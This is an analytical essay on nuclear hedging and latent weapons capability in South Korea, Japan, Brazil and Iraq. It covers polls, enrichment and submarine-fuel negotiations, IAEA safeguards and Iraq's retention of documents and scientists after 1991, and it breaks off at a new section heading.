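The Asan Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank in Seoul, has asked South Koreans since 2010 whether they support a nuclear arsenal of their own. About 56 per cent did in 2010 and about 76 per cent in 2025, its highest result up to then. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found 71 per cent support in December 2021. When it asked people to choose between a South Korean arsenal and American nuclear weapons stationed in the country, 67 per cent chose the arsenal and 9 per cent chose the American weapons.

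Those questions did not mention the possible consequences of building a bomb. In a 2023 survey by the Korea Institute for National Unification, a state research body, about 60 per cent of respondents favoured a national bomb at first, but fewer than 40 per cent still did when the question mentioned a consequence such as economic sanctions or the end of the American alliance. The Chicago Council had earlier listed possible consequences too, yet most respondents who supported a bomb did not change their minds. It is hard to know which result better predicts opinion in a real crisis. Respondents lose nothing by saying yes, whereas a government would have to weigh the kind of losses that helped to stop Park Chung-hee in 1976. The polls are better evidence that South Korean politicians can safely raise the idea than that voters would accept the consequences.

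### Yoon's remarks and the Washington Declaration

South Korean conservatives had campaigned for nuclear weapons for more than a decade when President Yoon Suk Yeol suggested in January 2023 that the country might need its own to deter North Korea. He also said that South Korea had the capacity to build them. In *Friendly Proliferation*, Chevreuil (2026) considers this a real change because it brought the debate to the presidency.

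Three months later Yoon and President Biden issued the Washington Declaration. It created the Nuclear Consultative Group, in which the two governments discuss how they would handle a nuclear crisis. Yoon gained a larger say in American nuclear planning in return for reaffirming the commitment to the NPT that South Korea had made in 1975. This resembles the strategy Takuya Kubo recommended to Japan in 1971, which was to make Washington worry enough about proliferation to maintain its guarantee.

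The Declaration followed Yoon's remarks, but they may not have caused it. North Korea was testing missiles frequently, and the United States had its own reasons to reassure an anxious ally. Still, no evidence has emerged that Yoon ordered any weapons work, and the talk quietened afterwards, as one would expect if he had been seeking reassurance. It did not stop entirely, and Chevreuil describes the question as still actively debated in Seoul.

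Such talk also has drawbacks. In the Biden administration's last weeks, the Energy Department put South Korea on its list of "sensitive" countries. Davenport (2025), in *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing*, explains that the label marks a proliferation risk. At the time, parliament was impeaching Yoon for declaring martial law, and he later lost office. Lee (2026), in *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*, reports that Eliot Kang, a former US non-proliferation official, warned in June 2026 that talk of nuclear arms could complicate South Korea's negotiations with Washington.

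### The joint fact sheet and the claim to Japan's terms

Yoon's successor, Lee Jae Myung, has not called for nuclear weapons, but he has come closer than Yoon did to acquiring the means to make them. After Lee met President Trump in October 2025, the two governments issued a joint fact sheet in which the United States said it "supports the process that will lead to" civil uranium enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. The United States also approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered attack submarines and promised to work on "avenues to source fuel".

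Both passages commit the United States to less than they may seem to. American support for enrichment and reprocessing is subject to US law and to the two countries' 123 agreement, which US law requires for significant civil nuclear trade. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors* notes that the submarine clause does not seem to commit Washington to supplying any technology or material. The current 123 agreement, from 2015, does not forbid South Korea to enrich or reprocess, but it restricts what the country may do with American-supplied material. A joint commission can identify an acceptable way for South Korea to enrich uranium to below 20 per cent, and Washington would then have to consent in writing.

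Seoul wants to replace case-by-case U.S. consent with standing advance approval for low-level enrichment and reprocessing, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea launches interagency team for U.S. talks on civil uranium enrichment* (2026). Japan has had such approval for reprocessing since 1988, and South Korean politicians often describe their aim as equal treatment with Japan. South Korea's acting foreign minister had already complained to the American ambassador about unequal treatment compared with Japan in 1975, when Washington was trying to cancel the French reprocessing plant.

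South Korea has a fair case for being allowed to enrich and reprocess. It runs a large reactor fleet, has applied the Additional Protocol since 2004 and has long accepted stricter American terms than other countries have. Connery (2026), in *Operationalizing U.S.–ROK Nuclear Cooperation*, adds that the United States has negotiated an agreement with Saudi Arabia that reportedly does not prohibit enrichment or reprocessing, although the Saudis have no commercial reactors and have resisted stronger safeguards. If Congress lets that agreement take effect, Seoul can argue that congressional opposition is no longer a reason to refuse South Korea.

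The comparison with Japan is weaker on two points. Washington gave way to Japan over a reprocessing plant that was ready to start, whereas South Korea has no enrichment plant. South Korea would also be making its request when many of its politicians and most of its voters favour a bomb, and 22 years after it admitted to undeclared enrichment and plutonium experiments.

Seoul also has a civil motive, which is to secure its fuel supply. South Korea imports about 94 per cent of its energy, and the war in Iran in 2026 disrupted the oil and gas it receives through the Strait of Hormuz. Connery reports that South Korean companies are investing in enrichment capacity in Ohio and buying enrichment services from the same American supplier. These contracts secure fuel without giving South Korea any latent capability, so the worry about supply is probably sincere. But the more fuel South Korea can secure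 abroad, the less it needs a plant at home to run its reactors, and the government is still asking for one. It says it also wants to offer fuel with the reactors it exports and to reduce its stock of used fuel.

### Where the talks stood in late 2026

The United States and South Korea held their first round of talks in Seoul on 2 and 3 June 2026. Reuters' *US, South Korea discuss nuclear cooperation in security talks* reports that South Korea's foreign ministry treated enrichment and reprocessing as "purely for civilian and commercial purposes" and handled the submarines separately because they involve a military use of nuclear material.

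Nearly six months later, the two governments had not held a second round of security talks. Lee's National Security Office has acknowledged that delays in South Korean investment projects held up the talks (Ji, 2026, *Seoul's deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington*). South Korea had promised to invest $350 billion in the same deal, and although neither commitment legally depends on the other, the two have become linked in practice. In the 1970s the United States threatened to withhold reactor loans if South Korea bought a reprocessing plant. Now South Korea wants US consent to such a plant but has been slow to make the promised investments.

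Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea* reports that on 29 October an American official in Seoul saw "opportunities for collaboration" on enrichment and reprocessing but said many issues were unresolved. The Democrats then won control of Congress in the November elections. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's $20B nuclear submarine project sparks fresh shipbuilding rivalry* (2026) says they are stricter on non-proliferation and that the outlook for the talks is increasingly uncertain.

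Meanwhile, on 6 November, South Korea's procurement agency approved a strategy for the country's nuclear submarine project, which may cost 28.9 trillion won ($21.6 billion) for three boats. Development is due to start in 2027, and the first boat is due to enter service in the late 2030s. The government has not secured the fuel. *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (Bahk, 2026) reports that the government wants a separate military agreement with the United States, because the 2015 agreement bars any military use of material supplied under it.

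It has been unclear where the fuel would come from. Davenport (2026), in *South Korea Announces Plans for Nuclear-Powered Submarines*, took the defence ministry's May plan to mean low-enriched fuel produced at home, and noted that a plant able to enrich the uranium could also enrich it further for weapons. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*, the IAEA specified in its first report on the project, issued in November, that South Korea would make the fuel itself from imported uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent.

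Enriching 1,000 atoms of natural uranium to 20 per cent uranium-235 removes about 965 of them, and removing about 27 more raises the share to 90 per cent. Submarine fuel enriched to 20 per cent has therefore undergone nearly all the enrichment it would need for a weapon, but South Korea cannot do the rest without an enrichment plant. Imported fuel alone would add little to its weapons option, but would add much more if Seoul also obtained the civil enrichment plant it wants, which diplomats are negotiating separately.

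Inspectors would find the fuel hard to track because submarines spend long periods at sea. Before South Korea can use it, the government must agree on special arrangements with the IAEA under Article 14 of its safeguards agreement, which no country has yet done. The two sides held their first technical meeting on 8 October. At the IAEA's Board of Governors on 18 November, China objected that all member states should decide how the agency monitors the fuel. According to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*, the United States replied that the IAEA already has authority to negotiate the arrangements.

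### Japan: hosting American weapons or making Japanese ones

Sato's three non-nuclear principles of 1967 commit Japan not to possess nuclear weapons, make them or let them into the country. Parliament adopted them as a resolution in 1971 but has never made them law. A government could drop the ban on entry and keep the other two principles. If an American submarine carrying nuclear missiles then docked at Yokosuka, Japan's latent capability would not change, because Japan would gain no bomb material, weapon of its own or design experience.

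The third principle has also been the least secure. In *Revisiting Japan's Non-Nuclear Principles*, Kuramitsu (2026) writes that Japan and the United States secretly agreed in 1960 that American ships could carry nuclear weapons through Japanese waters without consulting Tokyo. In 2010 the foreign minister, Katsuya Okada, told parliament that if Japan's security depended on a temporary port call by a nuclear-armed American ship, the government in office would have to decide and then explain its decision to the public. Later governments have upheld his statement.

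Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, had written the year before that one of Japan's three non-nuclear principles, the ban on the entry of nuclear weapons, was unrealistic for a country that relied on American nuclear protection. She had no such objection to the other two. On 11 November 2025 a member of parliament asked her whether the principles would stay in Japan's three main security documents, which the government was about to revise. She said the government upheld them "as a policy guideline at this stage" but would not say what the new documents would contain.

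In December an official speaking anonymously went much further and said that Japan should possess nuclear weapons. This was the only prominent remark in the debate that was clearly about a Japanese bomb, and the government has neither adopted the idea nor published a plan to carry it out. Takaichi told reporters at Nagasaki in August 2026 that her government's policy was unchanged and that it upheld the three principles and Japan's NPT obligations. But she again declined to discuss the wording of the documents, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Prime Minister Takaichi Spoke to the Press*.

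Her office may have been less neutral than that answer suggests. In June the Japan Innovation Party, her junior coalition partner, had proposed a "realistic review" of the ban on entry. Xinhua's *Japan PM's Office pressed JIP to go further in calling for review* (2026) relays a *Mainichi Shimbun* report that the Prime Minister's Office had asked the party to "go a step further" than Takaichi's own party felt able to. Xinhua is a Chinese state agency with an interest in making Japan look dangerous, but the Japanese newspaper it was repeating had cited a source in the party.

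By November the government was leaning towards keeping the three principles but adding an exception for emergencies, based on Okada's statement. Jiji Press' *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026) reports that ministers would make the final decision after talks between the ruling parties and advice from an expert panel. Later that month the *Asahi Shimbun* reported that the government might also remove a reference to the principles from its rules on arms exports, according to Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026). At the start of December the exception was still under consideration, and the documents were due by the end of the year.

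*Japan one step from crossing nuclear red line*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, treats the exception as a stage in a Japanese effort to acquire nuclear weapons. It says Japan has enough plutonium for about 5,500 warheads, though most of that plutonium is in Britain and France. The commentary is right that Japan's Foreign Ministry wanted in 1969 to preserve the potential to make weapons, but the exception would not increase that potential. Kuramitsu thinks clearer rules on American weapons could even make a Japanese bomb less attractive by strengthening the protection Japan already has. Albessard also reads the current debates more as an effort to reinforce the alliance than as a temptation to build a bomb.

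The Japanese government's interest in nuclear-powered submarines is more relevant to latency. In October 2026 Takaichi told parliament that the government would consider acquiring them in a "concrete and realistic manner", according to Global Times' *Koizumi uses China, Russia as pretext to adjust nuclear policy* (2026). The submarines would raise the same safeguards problem as South Korea's, and Japan already has an enrichment plant.

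Japanese poll results depend heavily on the question. Kuramitsu cites an *Asahi Shimbun* poll of August 2025 in which 69 per cent agreed with upholding the three principles. In a *Nikkei* poll that December, 46 per cent wanted to uphold them and 39 per cent wanted to review them. Opinion may have moved in four months, but the *Nikkei* figures also compare upholding the principles with reviewing them, which is milder than rejecting them. Someone who would admit an American submarine and someone who wants a Japanese bomb could both have chosen a review. In a 2023 survey that Albessard cites, 85 per cent wanted to keep American nuclear protection and about 67 per cent supported work towards nuclear disarmament, so many people must have wanted both.

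### What a recurring debate can prove

South Korea debates building its own nuclear weapons more openly than Japan, which faced far less American pressure in the 1970s. We would expect this difference if American coercion had left behind a suppressed wish for nuclear weapons, but it could also reflect the fact that South Korea borders a hostile state that has built nuclear weapons since the coercion ended. The old pressure also cannot easily explain the timing. Yoon spoke 46 years after Park suspended his programme, and interest in a bomb rose and fell during those years while the American restrictions on reprocessing remained in place.

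Past coercion better explains what Seoul is asking for now. South Korean diplomats are trying to loosen limits that date from the 1970s, which they resent partly because Japan escaped them. A government could want looser limits for the sake of its reactors, exports or standing, without considering a weapon.

North Korean and Chinese arms fit the timing of the debates better. Chevreuil names the North Korean threat as the main cause of the South Korean debate, with anxiety about American protection making it worse. In Japan, leading politicians discussed hosting American nuclear weapons in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, although a study group in the ruling party concluded that this would serve no national interest. The case for reviewing Japan's ban on the entry of nuclear weapons now includes China's growing arsenal and a new American nuclear cruise missile, which attack submarines may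 carry into Japanese ports starting sometime between 2032 and 2034. The possible arrival of these missiles gives the Japanese government a practical reason to settle the entry rules soon, whatever it thinks about building its own bomb.

Doubts about the United States help explain changes in South Korea's nuclear debate that the North Korean threat alone does not. The debate cooled when Washington offered more consultation in April 2023, even though North Korea did not disarm. That reassurance has since weakened. In June 2026 the Nuclear Consultative Group's joint statement omitted an earlier warning that a North Korean nuclear attack would end the regime, and Connery notes that the United States has moved missile defences from the region to the Middle East. North Korea's forces were also improving, so nobody can tell from timing alone how much of the present debate each cause explains.

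The evidence is harder to interpret when politicians are speaking to an American audience. Yoon's remarks and the unnamed Japanese official's may have been sincere, an attempt to obtain firmer promises, or both. A leader who has no plan to build a bomb and only wants more attention from Washington can sound just like Narang's insurance hedger. Open talk is some evidence against a secret programme, since it invites the scrutiny that a hider would want to avoid, but it does not help much in deciding whether a government is hedging.

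Technical preparation, such as building an enrichment plant much larger than South Korea's reactors needed, would be stronger evidence of hedging than speeches. South Korea currently has no enrichment plant, and the IAEA has concluded every year since 2007 that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use. Lee's request for permission to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel deserves more attention than Yoon's speeches, because granting it could shorten South Korea's breakout time even if the government never mentioned nuclear weapons.

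The debates may still affect policy by changing opinion in Washington. Chevreuil interviewed 42 American experts about letting allies acquire nuclear weapons. Half were opposed, but 19 thought the idea was viewed more favourably than five or ten years before, and five defined it as allowing an ally to stay within months of a bomb. South Korea was a common example. Experts do not make policy, and Elbridge Colby, who had written sympathetically about the idea before joining the Pentagon, has said that the United States would "strenuously oppose" such weapons, particularly in Europe. But South Korea's restraint has depended partly on the belief that building a bomb would end its alliance with the United States. If American leaders came to tolerate the idea, the high support for a bomb in polls that mention no consequences would become a better guide to what South Korean voters might accept.

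## Brazil: enrichment, a naval reactor and the refusal of the Additional Protocol

Brazil had no American garrison to lose and faced no imminent invasion by a neighbour, so outsiders had less leverage over it than over South Korea or Taiwan. They relied mainly on denying it nuclear fuel and technology, and Brazil responded by developing uranium enrichment in secret. It has since closed its nuclear test shaft and let in inspectors, but it still enriches uranium and now wants a nuclear-powered submarine.

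### The German deal and the secret programme

Brazil bought its first power reactor, Angra 1, from the American company Westinghouse and expected to run it on American fuel. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission said it could not guarantee fuel for Brazil's later reactors. In June 1975 Brazil signed an agreement with West Germany for up to eight reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology.

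Brazil's military government, in power since 1964, had refused to sign the NPT. According to *Brazilian Navy Nuclear Program*, an online encyclopaedia article, Brazilian diplomats accused the superpowers of using security as a pretext to deny advanced technology to developing countries. President Carter gave them more reason to think so in 1977, when he pressed West Germany to withhold the enrichment and reprocessing technology it had contracted to supply. West Germany kept to the contract but promised not to sell reprocessing technology to anyone else.

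Brazil still got little from the deal. The Netherlands, a partner in the European centrifuge company Urenco, would not let West Germany pass on centrifuge technology, so Brazil received an unproven enrichment method that used a lot of electricity. Only one of the eight reactors ever ran. Work on another stopped again in April 2023, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Brazil*.

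From the late 1970s, the armed forces ran a parallel programme that international inspectors did not see. The navy developed centrifuges, officially to fuel a submarine, while the air force worked on laser enrichment and the army on a reactor that could have made plutonium. The navy first enriched uranium in 1982, and President José Sarney announced this in 1987.

The refusals therefore probably left Brazil with more latent capability than the German deal would have, and with less supervision, because the German plants would have been under safeguards. But the armed forces wanted their own technology, so they might have built centrifuges even if Washington had been more generous.

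### The test shaft, Argentina and the treaty

The Brazilian air force drilled a shaft about 320 metres deep at its Cachimbo base in the Amazon, and the country's press exposed it in 1986. In September 1990 President Fernando Collor visited the base and threw a shovelful of lime into the shaft to mark its closure. Days later he told the United Nations that Brazil renounced even peaceful nuclear explosions, which it had previously claimed the right to conduct.

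The shaft is the strongest evidence that somebody in the armed forces wanted at least the option of a bomb. But *Prospects for Safeguarding Brazil’s Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (Spektor, 2017) concludes that Brazil explored the weapons option without setting up a weapons programme. Spektor notes that Brazil never published a list of the facilities in its secret enrichment programme, which makes his conclusion harder to check.

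Argentina, Brazil's old rival, had also secretly built an enrichment plant, which it announced in 1983. The two countries had signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, when both were under military rule. After civilians took over, each side got to see the nuclear work it had most feared in the other, when Sarney toured the Argentine plant in 1987 and President Raúl Alfonsín visited the Brazilian navy's centre at Aramar in 1988.

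In July 1991 Brazil and Argentina turned the visits into a system of mutual inspections. Their agreement banned nuclear explosives and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each government declares its nuclear material to ABACC, which sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. That December the two states, ABACC and the IAEA signed a second agreement, which added international inspections. According to the IAEA, it entered into force on 4 March 1994.

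Brazil was accepting safeguards on all its nuclear material more than four years before it joined the NPT in 1998, and its 1988 constitution already limited nuclear activity to peaceful purposes. In *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), the Brazilian government attributed its accession to the easing of tensions after the Cold War and to the treaty's consolidation in 1995. A government would be unlikely to admit yielding to pressure, but no specific threat to Brazil in 1998 is known.

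Domestic and regional changes explain the end of Brazil's weapons option better than coercion does, though they did not stop its centrifuge program. Collor wanted to bring the armed forces under control and open the economy, and the understanding with Argentina removed the only regional reason to build a bomb. Civilian rule alone is not a full explanation, since the secret work continued through Sarney's presidency. Outside pressure had some influence, because in 1992 the main nuclear suppliers made safeguards on all of a country's nuclear material a condition of new exports, and Brazil would have found it hard to buy from them if it had refused. But Brazil and Argentina had already agreed to such safeguards by then.

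### What Brazil kept

The state company Indústrias Nucleares do Brasil enriches uranium commercially at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro, using centrifuges leased from the navy. The plant opened in 2006, and by 2022 it could meet roughly 70 per cent of the enriched uranium needs of Angra 1, the smaller of Brazil's two working reactors. It is licensed to enrich uranium to no more than 5 per cent uranium-235.

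The navy keeps its own centrifuges at Aramar, in Iperó, 115 kilometres from the city of São Paulo. They too enrich to no more than 5 per cent, under safeguards. Brazil has no working reprocessing plant and said in a working paper for the 2022 NPT conference that it had no plans for one (Brazil 2022). A Brazilian weapons effort would therefore have to start from uranium.

Aramar also houses the prototype of the submarine's reactor. Pesquisa FAPESP (2025), the magazine of São Paulo's research foundation, reported that the navy considered assembly of the reactor section well advanced. Engineers will run the propulsion plant on steam from an ordinary boiler before loading nuclear fuel. France is helping with the hull and other non-nuclear parts.

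The submarine, the *Álvaro Alberto*, has been delayed repeatedly. In 2017, when Spektor wrote, the official completion date was 2027, ten years away. In August 2025, Naval News' *Brazil’s nuclear submarine program advances with new contract for Naval Group* gave 2034 at the earliest. By September 2026 the date was 2038, twelve years away, and the navy said it needed another $194 million a year, according to Petrov (2026), in *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*. The programme had by then cost close to 40 billion reais since 2008. The admiral in charge of it had nonetheless argued in March 2026 for three boats, so that one could always be at sea, as Army Recognition's *Brazil wants 3 nuclear submarines to cut response time* reports.

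### The screens at Resende

In early 2004, before Resende opened, Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see its centrifuges, which workers had surrounded with screens. Brazil said it had to protect its own design, which used magnetic bearings to reduce friction, and that inspectors could do their job by measuring the uranium that entered and left.

Those measurements would show whether any declared uranium had gone missing. They would show less reliably whether operators had fed in undeclared uranium or rearranged the pipes to enrich some of it further. Inspectors who can see the machines can estimate how much the plant could produce and look for connections that should not be there. Some critics also suspected that Brazil was hiding a copy of a Urenco design. The dispute came soon after the exposure of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's trade in centrifuges, and these critics worried that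 Iran would ask for screens too.

The two sides settled in November 2004. Brazil let inspectors see more of the pipes, valves and connections, but kept the centrifuges covered. This protected the design and let inspectors check for diversion, but it did not reveal where the design had come from. Washington was not very worried. On a visit to Brazil that October, Secretary of State Colin Powell had said he did not think the country was seeking a weapon.

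### Why Brazil refuses the Additional Protocol

Brazil has never signed an Additional Protocol, the type of agreement that brought South Korea's laser experiments to light. Its national defence strategy ruled out negotiating one unless the nuclear-armed states made progress on disarmament. At the NPT conference in May 2026, Brazil (2026) again called such protocols "voluntary, sovereign instruments" and argued that non-proliferation could not go forward without disarmament.

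Brazil also has a technical argument. Two agencies already inspect its plants, and it says that its navy's nuclear sites are the only military facilities in the world under IAEA safeguards. It can reasonably ask why it should accept more safeguards while the nuclear-armed states accept very few.

Critics reply that both agencies mostly check the same declared material, while the Protocol is aimed at undeclared material. Each year the IAEA reports no sign that Brazil has diverted *declared* material, but for Japan and South Korea, which have the Protocol, it concludes that *all* nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. Brazil's 2022 paper cites the narrower finding as proof of its good record. That finding does not cover undeclared material, which is the most relevant risk in a country that once ran an undeclared enrichment programme and has not published a list of its sites.

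Brazil's disarmament argument appears sincere, but refusing to sign the Protocol has put no visible pressure on the nuclear-armed states. The refusal does give Brazil something to trade. Spektor finds that Brazil has always resisted nuclear demands that looked like impositions and has accepted new commitments when they formed part of a wider bargain. In 2017 he reported that senior officials were privately discussing the Protocol for the first time, as a way to restore the submarine programme's standing after a corruption scandal. He also reported that Argentina was urging Brazil to reconsider. Neither the discussions nor Argentina's urging led Brazil to sign.

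### How safeguards treat submarine fuel

South Korea would take its submarine fuel out of safeguards under Article 14 of its agreement with the IAEA. Brazil's agreement with Argentina and the two agencies works differently. Under its Article 13, safeguards continue but "special procedures" apply while the material is in use. The process would run roughly as follows:

1. Brazil enriches the uranium and makes the fuel in plants where inspectors account for the material, with some protection for secret details.
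2. It tells the IAEA that it will use the material for propulsion and promises not to use it for weapons in the meantime.
3. The special procedures take over. Nobody has yet settled whether they start when the fuel leaves the factory, when workers load it into the reactor or at some other point.
4. During the boat's service ABACC keeps a record of how much fuel there is and what it contains.
5. Used fuel goes into a storage pool and later into dry storage, where ordinary safeguards resume.

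Inspectors worry most about the third and fourth steps. The fuel design is classified, so inspectors may have to work from nominal figures and confirm only that fuel is present. Spektor expected the IAEA to ask to check the fuel before loading, seal the reactor and examine the seals whenever the boat came into port. James Casterton, a contributor to Kwong and Dalton's *Navigating Responsible Stewardship of Nuclear-Powered Submarines* (2026), thinks navies are very unlikely to allow standard IAEA seals on working vessels.

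Refuelling makes Brazil's submarines harder to safeguard than Australia's. Australia will receive sealed reactors from Britain and the United States that never need new fuel, and their highly enriched uranium would be very difficult to get at. Brazil will use low-enriched fuel, which is much further from weapon material. But crews will open the reactor several times during the boat's life, and Brazil has the centrifuges to enrich diverted fuel further. Casterton therefore considers it especially important that inspectors can board Brazilian submarines in port or dry dock.

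The first core for the land prototype uses uranium enriched to 5.48 per cent, in rods too weak to survive battle shocks at sea. Some Brazilians expect the submarine to use less than 10 per cent, but a former head of the national nuclear commission spoke of 18 or 19 per cent, which would be nearly as close to weapon grade as South Korea's planned fuel. Resende's licence and the safeguards on its German equipment in principle rule out enrichment to that level there, so the navy would probably do it at Aramar, and ABACC and the IAEA would have to approve it. The submarine would then give Brazil a lawful reason to enrich uranium well beyond the level its power stations use.

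### The talks with the IAEA

Brazil asked for talks on special procedures in December 2021 and submitted a proposal in May 2022. InDepthNews' *Nuclear submarines and the Non-Proliferation Treaty* accused Brazil of trying to exempt its submarine fuel from safeguards. That overstates what Article 13 allows, though weak procedures could have much the same effect.

By November 2024, according to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), a report to its Board of Governors, inspectors had visited the sites and the agency had presented its own outline of safeguards measures. Its talks with Brazil were concentrating on the land prototype, which will need fuel before any submarine does. In September 2024 Brazil supplied updated design information for the prototype, and inspectors tested a way to check the building against the design without seeing secret details.

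Brazil told the NPT conference in May 2026 that regular consultations were continuing, but it did not claim an agreement. Once there is one, the IAEA's director general will send it to the Board "for appropriate action", a phrase that leaves open whether the Board must approve it. China wants member states to decide how such arrangements work. The Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, opposes this in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion* because Australia needs its own arrangement and would rather negotiate it with the agency's staff. South Korea now wants an arrangement too. Brazil's submarine is twelve years away, so the only reason for urgency is that whatever the agency accepts for the prototype may become the starting point for other countries.

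### A hedge or a wish for independence

Brazil's nuclear work has little to do with electricity. Its two reactors supply about 2 per cent of the country's power, and it could more easily buy their fuel abroad. The government says the submarine will defend the offshore waters that hold most of Brazil's oil, but its papers do not name an enemy. Layla Dawood, another contributor to Kwong and Dalton's volume, thinks the navy mainly wants recognition. She argues that the world can trust the project because the submarine is a matter of pride, and that only a country without serious threats could take so long over it.

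Her argument that pride drives the program is persuasive. A state hedging against a threat would not have let its schedule slip for decades, and Brazil has not faced such a threat since it made peace with Argentina. But this motive is less reassuring about capability, because centrifuges built for prestige enrich uranium as well as any others and a later government would inherit them.

Resentment of unequal rules also explains behaviour that can look like hedging, including the screens at Resende and the refusal of the Protocol. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva visited Aramar in August 2026, three months after his government cut the defence budget. He said a country of Brazil's size could not live with its head bowed, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *브라질 핵잠수함 사업 강행*, and added that the submarine would help Brazil stand level with members of the UN Security Council.

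Some Brazilians want the weapons option. Spektor records senior figures who thought Brazil should master the technology for a nuclear explosive, and Army Recognition's *Brazilian minister does not rule out developing nuclear weapons* reports similar talk from a minister in 2025. A 2020 public petition for a Brazilian bomb drew nearly 21,000 signatures, in a country of more than 200 million, and has been before a Senate committee since. None of this is government policy. Given the air force's shaft, it is fair to say that part of the military establishment was hedging in the 1980s. Since 1990 Brazil has had the capability but shown little sign of the intent, so even Narang's label of technical hedger fits only loosely.

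## Iraq: what was left of the nuclear programme after 1991

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and tried to build a nuclear weapon while a member. No patron persuaded it to stop. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, an American-led coalition bombed its nuclear plants, inspectors destroyed much of what survived, and UN sanctions cut off most of its trade. Iraq lost nearly all its plants, so its case shows what a government can keep after outsiders take everything they can find.

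Most of the evidence comes from the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion. People often call its 2004 report the Duelfer Report, after Charles Duelfer, the CIA adviser who led the team. His investigators could question captured ministers and scientists, search their offices and read their files, which nobody has been able to do in the other countries.

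### The programme at its peak

*Nuclear*, the Iraq Survey Group's volume on the programme, describes how Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in June 1981 pushed Iraq towards secret uranium enrichment. By early 1991 several thousand people worked on the programme. Iraq had invested most in electromagnetic separation, which uses magnets to bend a beam of uranium ions so that the lighter uranium-235 lands in a separate collector. It was starting up a plant for this at Tarmiya and building a copy at Ash Sharqat. German engineers had also brought Iraq centrifuge designs based on Urenco's technology. At Al Athir, designers were working on a bomb that a missile could carry.

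After invading Kuwait, Iraq began a crash programme to make one nuclear weapon. It planned to seize research reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards and enrich some of it further in 50 centrifuges. But it had only one centrifuge running, on a test stand, and Tarmiya had produced far too little enriched uranium for a bomb.

### What bombs and inspectors destroyed

Air raids in early 1991 wrecked much of Tuwaitha, the main nuclear research centre, and largely destroyed both electromagnetic plants. They also hit the plants that extracted uranium and prepared it for enrichment. The coalition missed the main centrifuge laboratory at Rashdiya because it did not know it existed.

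In April 1991 the UN Security Council gave the IAEA the job of abolishing Iraq's nuclear programme. Iraq's first declaration hid most of it. Inspectors seized electromagnetic equipment that summer and weapons documents in September, and Iraq admitted more after each seizure. It dug up large amounts of buried equipment and handed it over for destruction. In 1992 the IAEA demolished Al Athir. The highly enriched reactor fuel was also removed from the country.

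Iraq put some of the remains to ordinary use. The plant near Mosul that had prepared uranium for Tarmiya later made paint pigments. In 2000, copper coils from the electromagnetic programme went to a metals company, and an Iraqi video from April 2002 shows such scrap going into a smelter.

### What Iraq kept

At the end of May 1991 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, ordered officials to collect all documents and equipment that would reveal NPT violations. He also told them to leave at least one set of the nuclear documents and some equipment with a senior scientist. Iraq Survey Group investigators learned that guards had moved papers between safe houses for four years and kept some in a railway wagon that shuttled between Baghdad and western Iraq.

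When Kamel fled to Jordan in August 1995, guards burned about a quarter of the documents. They drove the rest to his chicken farm so that the government could blame him for hiding them. They then invited UN inspectors to see the supposed discovery. The inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on top of the boxes, as if someone had just thrown dirt over them.

Two scientists kept more documents and equipment. In 2003 Mahdi al-Ubaydi, who had led the centrifuge programme, gave coalition forces some components and a complete set of workable blueprints that he had hidden at his home. An electromagnetic specialist had kept technical reports, foreign patents, pure graphite and a mass spectrometer, which measures the isotopes in a sample.

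The government probably no longer had plans for any of this. Al-Ubaydi said that Kamel had approved the hiding place in 1991 and Saddam's son Qusay had confirmed the order in 1992, but that nobody had contacted him about it since. A government that meant to use the blueprints would probably have checked on them in the next eleven years. By 1997 Iraqi weapons staff faced the death penalty for keeping such documents. Saddam's science adviser, Amir al-Sa'di, thought that scientists who had kept nuclear material at home had acted alone.

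Iraq made a larger effort to keep its nuclear staff. It dissolved the weapons organisation in March 1992 and moved many of the scientists, often in whole teams, to the Military Industrial Commission, which ran the state arms companies. At the Ibn Sina company, chemists purified phosphoric acid by methods similar to those used to extract uranium.

In its key findings, the Iraq Survey Group calls these transfers "a bid to retain the intellectual core" of the weapons programme, but in a later chapter it admits that investigators found no clear indication of their purpose. One scientist believed that Iraq was keeping researchers together for a future programme. Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, who took over the commission in 1997, said that managers had placed people according to their skills. Iraq also needed engineers to rebuild after the bombing, so the key findings overstate the evidence.

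The government stopped former weapons scientists from leaving their jobs or the country. In the late 1990s it raised pay at the Military Industrial Commission and the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission to keep them. It also brought universities into the work of both bodies. The Military Industrial Commission increased the number of university research projects it sponsored from about 40 in 1997 to about 3,200 in 2002. Investigators found no nuclear weapons research among these projects. Huwaysh said he had started the expansion because professors were leaving for better-paid jobs in industry.

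These measures were also a sign that Iraq was losing scientists. In 1997 Huwaysh had abolished the extra pay that former weapons scientists received. By 1999 conditions at the Atomic Energy Commission were so poor that many scientists were leaving, and Saddam then forbade them to go.

### Why the ability to restart decayed

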